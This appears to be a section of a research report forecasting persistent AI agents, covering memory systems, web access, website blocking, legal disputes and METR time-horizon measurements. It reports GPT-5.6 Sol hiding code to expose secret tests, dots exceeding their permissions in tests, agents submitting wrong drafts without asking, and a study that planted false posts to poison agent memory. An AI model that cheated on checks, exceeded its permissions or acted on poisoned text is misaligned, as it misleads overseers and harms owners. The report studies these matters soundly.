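| HEARTBEAT.md | Jobs to do in the background | Start of a session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Start of a session |
| Daily notes, by date | Observations, session summaries and details | Today's and yesterday's after a reset; older ones through search |

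Before compacting a long conversation, OpenClaw can use a language model to pick out anything worth saving. Details go into the daily notes. From time to time, a background process condenses useful material from those notes into MEMORY.md, which the developers intend as a short, curated file rather than a log. They call this process dreaming, the name OpenAI uses for ChatGPT's background updates.

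By default, the background wake-ups run in the same session as the owner's conversation. The developers reasonably wanted an agent that has just read the inbox to be able to discuss it. But while the owner sees only the alerts, everything the agent reads on a wake-up, from a newsletter to a stranger's post, enters the same working context as the owner's words, and the agent can save it to the same files.

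### False memories from background reading

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens with false information. They built a private copy of Moltbook, the social network for agents, and planted false posts, including recommendations for software versions with known security holes. OpenClaw agents came across a planted post during a wake-up and then did unrelated work for their owners.

The agents saved none of the false claims to long-term memory when the owner never asked them to save anything. When the owner casually asked them to "jot down anything interesting from today", they saved the claim in 27 per cent of runs. When the owner asked them to review the whole session and update MEMORY.md, they saved it in 91 per cent. In a new session after that last request, the claim misled the agent in 76 per cent of runs, or 42 per cent if the agent had web search. Nobody had told the agents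 to keep the claim or given them a hidden instruction; they had read a plausible claim and saved it with everything else.

Those figures come from agents directed to a single post. When the false post was one of 20, even the most thorough save request preserved it in only 29 per cent of runs, and it misled the agent in 18 per cent of later sessions. All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model, and stronger models may be harder to mislead. The zero result, however, depended on agents saving nothing unless asked, so it may not hold for a version of OpenClaw that condenses its notes by default.

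Ding and colleagues describe a stored record's life as a cycle in which an agent observes, writes, validates, organises, retrieves, acts, updates, forgets, audits and rolls back. In the 435 works they surveyed, researchers focused more on accumulating and retrieving records than on checking, repairing or removing them. This matters because an agent's records include permissions, passwords and promises to other people as well as facts. A saved login can keep working long after the owner meant to withdraw it. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, labelling each note with its source and running wake-ups in a separate session. Both measures would take little effort.

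### What survives fifty sessions

Memory can also decay with no outside interference. Zhu and colleagues tested this with ten memory systems and, for comparison, a model with the full history in its prompt. They generated conversations for six kinds of assistant, such as one for a researcher and one for a household. The user stated each test fact in the first eight sessions. Later sessions added similar facts about other people and repeatedly changed some of the user's own details. The researchers asked the same questions at ten points between session 8 and session 50 and scored the answers by a fixed rule.

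The table gives the accuracy at session 50 on facts that had never changed, with the fall since session 8 in percentage points.

| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 8% (−85) | 94% (−6) | 97% (0) |
| Search over raw records | 58% (−37) | 62% (−37) | 69% (−29) |
| Self-managed notebook | 19% (−29) | 87% (−3) | 92% (−5) |
| Consolidation | 7% (−45) | 2% (−47) | 8% (−83) |

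With the two newer models, the notebook works almost as well as having the whole history available, and its performance hardly declines. A better model improves results with search much less, because it can't use a passage that the search failed to return.

Consolidation keeps the latest session word for word and summarises everything older. It did very badly with every model in the table. A summary rewritten after every session also did badly, losing 56 per cent of the facts by session 50 with GPT-6 Luna and 60 per cent with Claude Haiku 5.5. However, the researchers limited both methods to about 2 per cent of the length of the history, while the notebook's instructions set no limit. The notebook may have done better partly because it had more room.

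The split was similar for details that had changed. Search over raw records gave an out-of-date value for more than half of them, while the notebook did so for 6 per cent with GPT-6 Luna and 4 per cent with Claude Haiku 5.5. Questions about the changes themselves were harder. In longer tests of 200 sessions, GPT-6 Luna had the complete history in its prompt. When a detail had gone through 30 versions, it gave the current value 83 per cent of the time but the number of versions only 6 per cent of the time. An agent that needs this count should keep it as a note from the start.

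At session 30, Zhu and colleagues also changed the model that maintained the memory. Replacing GPT-6 Luna with GPT-4o mini lowered the share of early facts that survived in a notebook to session 50 by 18 percentage points, compared with making no change. The opposite swap raised it by 21 points. The swaps had little effect on stores of searchable records. An owner who moves an agent to a cheaper model may therefore damage its memory permanently, because a later upgrade can't restore deleted notes.

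The researchers made these tests harder than normal use by packing the conflicting versions of 200 sessions into 50, which few real users would do. But they also made them easier by asking direct questions. Accuracy dropped when they instead requested something that depended on the fact, such as an email to "my current nutritionist", which required the assistant to recall who that was. When the agents failed, they usually produced a finished-looking draft with the wrong name or a blank instead of asking the user.

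The time span is a bigger limitation. The example agent in New York would reach 200 sessions in eight days if every wake-up counted as a new session, although most would leave nothing worth recording. An agent that starts work in 2027 and is still active at the end of 2030 will have had years to lose information. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, at least for chat. Keeping the notebook and answering the test questions with GPT-6 Luna cost $3.30 for 18 histories of 50 sessions each, or less than half a cent per session, not counting calls the researchers could answer from a cache.

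### Remembering and getting better at the job

Learning from experience is harder than recalling a name. *Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on 120 chains of professional assignments, each with five levels. In one, an engineer's assistant must compare two versions of a processor design, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes to the older version, get security approval and write a notice for customers. The agent must pass each level to reach the next. Its weights stay fixed, but it can keep notes and skills from everything it has done.

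The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the chains, even with feedback and one chance to revise each failed submission. The median agent passed the first level 62.5 per cent of the time and all five levels 8.3 per cent of the time. An agent with a 62.5 per cent chance at every level would finish about 9.5 per cent of the chains, so the decline is not evidence that memory either failed or helped. Testing this would require running the same agents with their notes wiped before each chain, a comparison that the benchmark's designers recommend but did not make.

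In tests with feedback on the same six models, agents using the OpenClaw harness passed 16.8 per cent of levels on average, and those using a rival harness, Hermes-Agent, passed 28.2 per cent. The harnesses differ in more than their memory, but the gap is big enough to show the software around a model matters a great deal. None of the agents used GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots at their launch, so current scores are probably higher.

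*DyadMem* (2026), which tests whether an agent learns how to work with one particular user, comes closer to isolating memory. All 20 models in the study answered well when the researchers gave them a perfect set of notes. Their scores fell sharply when they had to record, update and retrieve the notes themselves, and even leading models deleted things they should have kept. Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness. GPT-6 Luna answered at least 97 per cent of questions correctly when given clean evidence. Most of the errors arose earlier, when a system stored the wrong thing or retrieved the wrong passage. Developers can improve storage and retrieval without waiting for a new kind of model.

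### Companies can withdraw memory

An agent's memory can also end because its provider switches the feature off. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) set out to audit the privacy of nine popular assistants with long-term memory. Two of them, Meta AI and Perplexity, supported it in early 2026 but dropped it during the study. The researchers focused on free accounts, so some paying customers may have kept the feature. Nine assistants over a few months are too small a sample for a base rate, but the two removals show that providers don't always keep memory after launching it.

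Meta soon returned to the idea. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) lists Muse, which Meta released in September, among the products that now hold long-term memory. But a new product with an empty memory doesn't give owners their old assistant back. A company can remove memory for millions of users in one update, so the broadest count of agents could fall abruptly even if demand and chip supply stayed the same.

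It is also hard to tell from outside what an assistant remembers. Jarin and colleagues gave five assistants the details of invented people, then looked for traces of those details. On average, the memory pages that users can open showed about 20 per cent less than the assistants had stored. Forty-eight hours after the researchers deleted everything, all five assistants could still reveal some of the details. Memory settings and deletions are therefore imperfect evidence of whether an agent exists.

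### Are notes enough?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that notes are only a workaround. If they are right, an agent can reread its notes to recover information, but doing so won't make it more skilled, however good the notes are.

This view has some merit. Much of what people learn at work is hard to put into words, such as which supplier's excuses to believe. Notes also take up limited space in the prompt, while knowledge in the weights does not. And a model can ignore a note, as GPT-4.1 mini did in nearly half of the changed-fact jobs where search had found the right value. *RPMem*'s results suggest that some personal information can be more useful stored in parameters than in a long transcript.

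The main argument for notes is how fast they have improved. Accuracy with the self-managed notebook rose from 19 per cent with GPT-4o mini to 87 per cent with GPT-6 Luna and 92 per cent with Claude Haiku 5.5, without any agent training on its own experience. Each new model makes every existing notebook more useful. Additional weights trained for one model generally don't fit its successor, so an agent that learned that way might have to relearn everything after each upgrade. Notes also let millions of agents share one copy of a model, and let owners read and correct what an agent has recorded.

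Notes are enough memory for an agent to count as persistent in this report. Muse, Dots and OpenClaw are already on the market without anything better, so a forecast of always-on agents in 2030 doesn't need to assume a breakthrough in learning.

Notes might get an agent through the delayed memory tests, but they may not be enough for it to match a median skilled adult in a job that takes months to learn. The present evidence is too limited to show whether they are, because the benchmark built to measure improvement doesn't separate the effect of memory from the model's ability, and the longest tests of decay stop at 200 sessions. The number of persistent generally intelligent agents in 2030 depends partly on this, so a forecast should allow for the possibility that better note-taking won't be enough.

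## Tools and access to websites

An agent can resume an unfinished job if its notes are in the prompt. To finish the job, it usually needs access to someone else's system, such as an inbox, a shop or an airline's booking page. The agent can use either an interface built for software or the pages people use, and the system's owner may refuse access through either.

### Tool calls, connectors and browsers

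Every tool has a name, a description and a list of inputs, which the model fills in. To look for a flight, the model might call a tool named "search flights" with New York, Chicago and 14 January. The harness sends those values to a travel company's API, an interface meant for programs. A call like this is quick, uses few tokens and doesn't break when a web page is redesigned, but somebody has to build each tool.

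Connectors reduce that work. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024, a company sets up a server that describes its tools in a common format. Any harness that follows the standard can fetch the descriptions, show them to the model and send the model's calls back to the server. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry notes that OpenAI's business customers can build their own connectors using MCP.

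Most websites have no connector, so agents also use ordinary pages. The harness can give the model either the page's text with a list of its buttons and fields, which is compact but may omit anything that appears only in an image, or a screenshot. After each screenshot, the model replies with a place to click or text to type, and the harness carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) described an agent that controlled web pages this way. By that summer, ChatGPT agent had a visual browser, a text browser, a command line and connectors, and the model picked whichever suited the task, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent With Virtual Computer and Web Access* (2025).

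Bad page design can stop an agent from completing a task. web.dev's developer guide, *Build agent-friendly websites*, warns that a model's visual analysis may filter out very small controls, and that agents working from screenshots get confused if the "add to cart" button's position changes between product categories. WebMCP, a proposal from Google and Microsoft engineers, would avoid these problems by letting a site publish its search and checkout as functions that an agent calls directly. TinyFish's *The Structured Surface* lists Expedia, Booking.com and Target among the companies testing it in Chrome, but Firefox and Safari haven't committed to supporting it.

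### Booking a trip

Suppose the owner in New York asks the agent to book a flight to Chicago and two nights in a hotel. How each step can fail depends on the method the agent uses.

| Step | Through a connector | Through a browser |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Returns fares as data, if the airline has a connector | An anti-bot check may stop the agent before it sees a fare |
| Log-in | The owner has granted access in advance, but the grant can expire | The site may send a code to the owner's phone |
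| Choice | The agent sees only the details the company supplies | The agent may misread the conditions or click the wrong fare |
| Payment | Works only if the connector includes checkout | The bank may ask the owner to approve the charge |
| Confirmation | Returns a booking number | The agent may mistake an error page for a failed booking and book twice |

Logging in is awkward for an agent that works while its owner is asleep. ChatGPT agent pauses at a log-in page and asks its owner to take over the browser. OpenAI captures no screenshots during that time, which helps to keep the password private. The agent's cloud browser then keeps the cookies, small files that a site uses to recognize a visitor who has already signed in, for later tasks. If a cookie expires overnight, the agent has to wait for its owner to wake up and log in again. Notebookcheck points out that anyone who has such a cookie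 can enter the account without the password or the second factor.

Payment has become more automatic. OpenAI's January 2025 agent, Operator, asked its user to enter payment details and confirm each order, and was trained to decline bank transactions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*. Shopify's checkout tools now let a compatible agent update order details and submit the order once the buyer confirms, but they return control to the buyer if the shop requires authentication, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*.

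The agent may not reach the payment step for this trip. Engadget reports that Delta has no integration that lets outside agents book flights through its website. The airline did not confirm whether it deliberately blocks particular agents, but VirasoroVirtual's *Los sitios web empiezan a cerrarle la puerta a los agentes* (2026) lists it among the companies that do. The agent could still do most of the work by comparing fares elsewhere, choosing a flight and sending its owner a link, but the owner would have to make the booking.

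### How well agents handle a screen

Models have become much better at operating computers. OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. OpenAI reported a score of 38.1 per cent for Operator's model in January 2025. Anthropic reported 61.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and OpenAI reported 75.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, slightly above the 72.4 per cent that people achieved. The benchmark's designers revised it in mid-2025, so the first score isn't strictly comparable with the later ones, but the revision can't plausibly explain why scores nearly doubled. GPT-6 Astra, which powers dots, is newer than all three models.

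AI agents are still unreliable at shopping. Visa tested 22 models from 12 laboratories, and their shopping agents failed in about 43 per cent of runs, according to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox*. In more than half of the failures, or more than one run in five, the agent bought something that did not match the customer's stated requirements, which is worse for the customer than buying nothing. The best models will do better than this average, but few people would let an agent with anything like that error rate spend money unsupervised, and permission rules are likely to stay strict until it falls.

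### Inside Dots and Muse

A dot's cloud computer is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a company's servers and is separate from the owner's device. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that the dot can also use the owner's laptop with permission. According to The Indian Express, the dot signs in to websites with saved passwords that the model never sees. This is a sensible precaution because a malicious web page can contain instructions for the model to reveal passwords, but the model could still misuse an account that is already open.

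Owners can set rules for what a dot may do alone and when it must ask. Changing a password or permanently deleting data always requires explicit consent, Mint reports. An automatic check called auto-review examines any action that could affect the owner's accounts or share information, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the dot. In one test, OpenAI changed dots' permissions partway through a series of tasks. It found some moderately serious cases of dots exceeding their permissions, but no severe breaches.

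A dot with no assigned task looks for ways to help, within the read-only limits described earlier. Riley describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. The tester's dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval to send it.

Muse has a similar design. According to *Les sites web tel qu'Amazon, Delta et JPMorgan Chase ferment leurs portes*, its virtual machine holds both the agent and the owner's data, and owners can message the agent in Muse's own app or on WhatsApp. Meta says that passwords and payment details go into secure storage, and that the agent can use them without seeing them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon objects that Muse appears to capture and store Amazon customers' credentials. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Meta's system can store a password without showing it to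 the model.

OpenAI has also previewed specialist dots for employers. Each has its own identity and credentials and does one job, such as processing invoices. These could matter for the 2030 count because even a company with few employees can create one for each job it needs done.

### How websites identify agents

A request to a website normally includes the name of the software that sent it, called the user-agent string. Many sites also publish a file, robots.txt, that tells named programs which pages they may visit. Both depend on the software's operator being honest. The AI company Perplexity declined to give the shopping assistant in its Comet browser a name that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a more detailed file that sets out what agents may do on a site. It argues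 that many agents would obey such rules if they existed, and that sites could then concentrate on blocking the rest.

An agent's signature is harder to fake than its name. In a system called Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs its requests with the secret key, and the website checks the signatures against the public key. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* also describes anonymous tokens for people who don't want to identify themselves. A site where someone is already a customer can issue them a token, which their agent can show to other sites as evidence that a real person is behind the request. Neither signatures nor tokens prove that the agent has understood what its owner wants to buy.

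Agents that don't identify themselves have to get past the defences that sites built against fraud and scraping. These defences look for automated behaviour and often respond with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. The defences also stop some agents that sites want to admit. Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners, yet its verification checks have interrupted Muse. Zillow, the property site, says its defences against scraping sometimes catch agents that it permits.

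Many website owners will never decide how to treat agents, so default settings matter. Cloudflare filters traffic to many websites. Engadget reports that, since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default setting for new domains has blocked agents from pages that display advertising but still admitted search crawlers. Owners can change the setting.

### Amazon against Perplexity

A website can also forbid agents in its terms of service and go to court. The leading American case began in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet's assistant. A federal judge temporarily barred the assistant from customers' Amazon accounts in March 2026. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, lifted the ban. It rejected another attempt by Amazon in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

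Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The outcome depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the judges understood Comet:

1. The browser on the user's own computer fetches a page from Amazon.
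2. The assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions, which the assistant carries out in the browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user is the one accessing Amazon, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person the law could punish.

This reasoning may not protect dots or Muse, because their browsers run in the cloud and their requests need not pass through the owner's computer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents built this way carry more legal risk, and that greater autonomy might also change the result. An agent that keeps working when its owner's laptop is off has to run on another computer, which weakens its maker's defence. An OpenClaw agent on a home computer looks more like Comet, except that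 it may start shopping when nobody is using the computer.

The court left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service, so a win under the hacking law doesn't end the dispute. Ropes & Gray points to an earlier case about scraping public LinkedIn pages, in which the data company hiQ won an appeal under the same law. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

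In its amended complaint of 21 September, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December a judge narrowed the lawsuit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case has not reached a final judgment.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

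Company policies on agents' mistakes conflict. Best Buy's terms make customers responsible for what their agents do. JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, warned in October that customers who hand over their log-in details could be responsible if an agent takes an unwanted action. But American Express covers eligible charges that result from an agent's error, and Stripe protects some purchases made through its Link wallet, NDTV Profit reports. If an agent buys the wrong television from Best Buy, whether its owner gets the money back may therefore depend on which card the agent used. The companies wrote these terms themselves and can change them, so neither shops nor owners have much certainty.

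### Will websites open or close?

Amazon has the clearest commercial reason to keep agents out. Its advertising sales are likely to reach nearly $84 billion in 2026, much of it from merchants who pay for prominence in search results, according to The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?*. An agent that goes straight to the right product makes those placements less valuable. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, and in September it blocked Meta's Muse after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Williams Sonoma has also banned outside shopping agents but kept its own, Olive, according to KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen* (2026).

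Banks have a stronger objection to agents. JPMorgan and Charles Schwab block them from customers' accounts for security reasons. An agent that can log in to an account and move money is dangerous if someone hijacks it, and one fraudulent transfer can cost far more than a bank would gain from satisfying many customers who use agents.

The argument for opening websites to agents is based on competition. Meta argues that a business that refuses a personal agent is refusing the customer who uses it. Walmart, Best Buy and Sephora have made agreements with Meta, and Shopify has opened its network of shops to agents. HeadTopics' *KI-Agenten* (2026) reports a study of the public control files of 79 large American retailers. One retailer explicitly allowed a named AI agent in 2024, six did in 2025 and 16 did in 2026. The number of individual permissions rose from one to 22 to 63 over the same years.

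Those figures measure willingness to let agents in, but a site that admits agents may not let them buy. Gap's file allows eight agents, but NDTV Profit lists Gap among the shops that let agents browse but not complete purchases. VirasoroVirtual, however, lists Gap among Meta's partners for purchases through Muse. If both are right, the agents Gap admits can browse, but they need a separate deal to buy.

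Most large consumer sites will probably eventually admit agents that identify themselves and come from companies they have agreements with. Yelp already admits agents that pay for its data licence, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said the company could work with outside agents on suitable commercial terms. This would favour Meta and OpenAI over small developers and people who run OpenClaw at home. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, would have good reason to dislike such restrictions, because it defends automated access partly on the grounds that independent tools help people compare prices.

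### Which barriers reduce the number of agents

Most of these barriers restrict what agents can do without changing how many there are. An agent that can't shop at Amazon or log in to Chase still counts if it has searched the web or checked an inbox in the past 30 days. Permission rules don't change the count either, since a dot that must ask before every payment is still active. Purchases are also a small part of what agents are used for at present. Bain, a consultancy, estimates that agents make 0.4 per cent of the world's transactions.

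Losing access to email would be much more serious. Checking an inbox is the basic job of an always-on agent, and Google and Microsoft run a great many people's inboxes. If either company restricted rival agents, millions of those agents might have nothing useful to do when they run. VirasoroVirtual reports that some Muse users on Reddit say Google has already blocked their accounts for suspicious activity. These are anecdotes, and fraud checks are a more likely cause than a policy against Muse, but an owner who risks losing an email account may well switch the agent off.

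Blocked websites could also lower the number of agents indirectly, by making them less useful to keep. Under the earlier formula for churn, if frustration with blocked sites raised monthly churn from 20 to 25 per cent, the number of agents would settle a fifth lower, even if sign-ups stayed the same. That effect is substantial, but small compared with the uncertainty about how many people will want an agent at all.

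Self-supporting agents are the exception, because access determines whether they can exist. Other agents can ask their owners to complete a CAPTCHA or a bank's security check, but self-supporting agents have to open accounts, receive payments and buy computing with nobody to vouch for them. The more websites require a verified customer behind each agent, the fewer self-supporting agents there can be.

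## How long agents can work without help

An agent that a website admits must still do its job correctly without supervision. The best-known measure of how much a model can do alone is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent runs for two hours.

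### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean, a kind of average, of the times of those who succeeded. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length:

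chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is half. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80 per cent chance of success.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 16 hours, the longest that METR's tasks could then measure reliably. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80 per cent horizon as four hours. Those two figures fit a curve with b = 1, on which the horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95 per cent and under ten minutes at 99 per cent. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, so the last two figures are only an illustration.

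| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
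| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | Not available |

The first four rows come from METR's January release (METR, 2026), which expanded the current task set to 228 tasks. The horizon for Opus 4.6 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and its interval comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's 20 November update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

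Agents' time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January, METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the speed-up came from the new task set, since the old one gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months in the November update.

The longest horizons are also the least certain. In the January set, people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks that METR puts at eight hours or more, and the other lengths are estimates. The full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

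### Is progress speeding up?

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded on 5 November that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which includes unreleased models, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

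METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI helping with the research, though with much uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

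The cause matters for a forecast to 2030. If AI is speeding up its own development, the doubling time could keep shrinking. If extra spending is responsible, the pace depends on how long companies can keep raising their budgets. METR also warns that its index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

### A thousand steps in a row

A long horizon still describes one task at a time. A persistent agent goes from job to job and keeps the results, so small error rates have time to add up. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the other steps. Then

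chance that all n steps succeed = p^n

If an agent has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each step right, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 37 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, that chance falls to about one in 23,000. The example agent in New York wakes 26 times a day, so at ten steps per wake-up it would pass 1,000 steps in less than four days.

This estimate is too pessimistic for routine work because it assumes that steps are independent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that handled an inbox properly today will therefore probably do so tomorrow. Retrying has limited benefit for the same reason, since an agent fails some tasks every time.

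Agents can also check their work. If an agent finds and fixes nine in ten of its errors, its error rate drops from one in 1,000 steps to one in 10,000, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 37 to 90 per cent. This method suits programming, where an agent can run tests, read the error message and try again. It suits shopping much less, because a mistake may go unnoticed until the wrong television arrives, and a payment is harder to reverse than a change to code.

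A check helps less if the model that misread a page also does the checking, and less still if the model cheats on it. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it hiding code in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness, and the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of apparent successes illegitimate.

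Few owners, though, need an agent to run without error until 2030, as long as its errors are reliably found and fixed about as fast as they arise. At 260 steps a day and one error per 1,000 steps, the New York agent makes about 0.26 errors a day, or one every four days. Each error might leave a wrong note or an unfinished job. If the owner or the agent clears up 5 per cent of the outstanding ones each day, the backlog settles at 0.26 ÷ 0.05, or about five, by the same arithmetic as churn. With no repairs, it would reach 95 in a year.

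### How often people step in

The best data on how coding agents do with real assignments comes from two OpenAI reports. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents, with another agent judging whether each had succeeded. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

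OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the gain may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026).

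Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Without help, agents completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35 per cent of those to launch one and 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. A dot does similar work when it watches an inbox and reports problems, so the high success rate on monitoring is encouraging for always-on agents. But the median researcher's use of these agents came to $2,400 a day in October at list prices, far more than a household would pay.

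### Work with no answer key

Agents do worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That month, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

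Giving an agent more time and money doesn't necessarily help. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, spending up to $10,000 per run. Volunteers competing at the same task had already made 82 documented improvements. METR estimated the budget above which people achieved more than the models for the same money, and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, of about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively, though the newest models might do better. People needed around 16 hours for each percentage point, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

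*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, tested whether models could run a simulated vending machine business. The work combined open-ended judgement with a long series of simple jobs, such as ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. A full run took more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. A model might wrongly assume that an order had arrived, then start making irrelevant complaints, and models rarely recovered. These failures didn't coincide with the context window filling up, so more memory would not have prevented them.

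Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with a real shop in Anthropic's office in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran it for about a month and lost money, partly because it sold some goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. Both experiments used models that are now well over a year old, so their failure rates are out of date. They still show how a bad decision about stock or prices affects every later day, which a test with one task and one score would not reveal.

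### Are the benchmark tasks too tidy?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to show much about how agents would perform in real jobs. A computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few limit resources or penalize mistakes heavily. METR concedes most of this, and found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks. In a later study (METR, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed automatic tests on 38 per cent of real software issues, but none of the 15 submissions that METR reviewed by hand could go into the project unchanged.

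Naam uses the companies' own data to estimate the gap. After an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Much of that difference comes from which people the agents are compared with. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave a gap of about three or four times, which is still large but only two doublings. METR has also found similar exponential growth outside software, from different starting points, so untidy work may delay the trend without stopping it.

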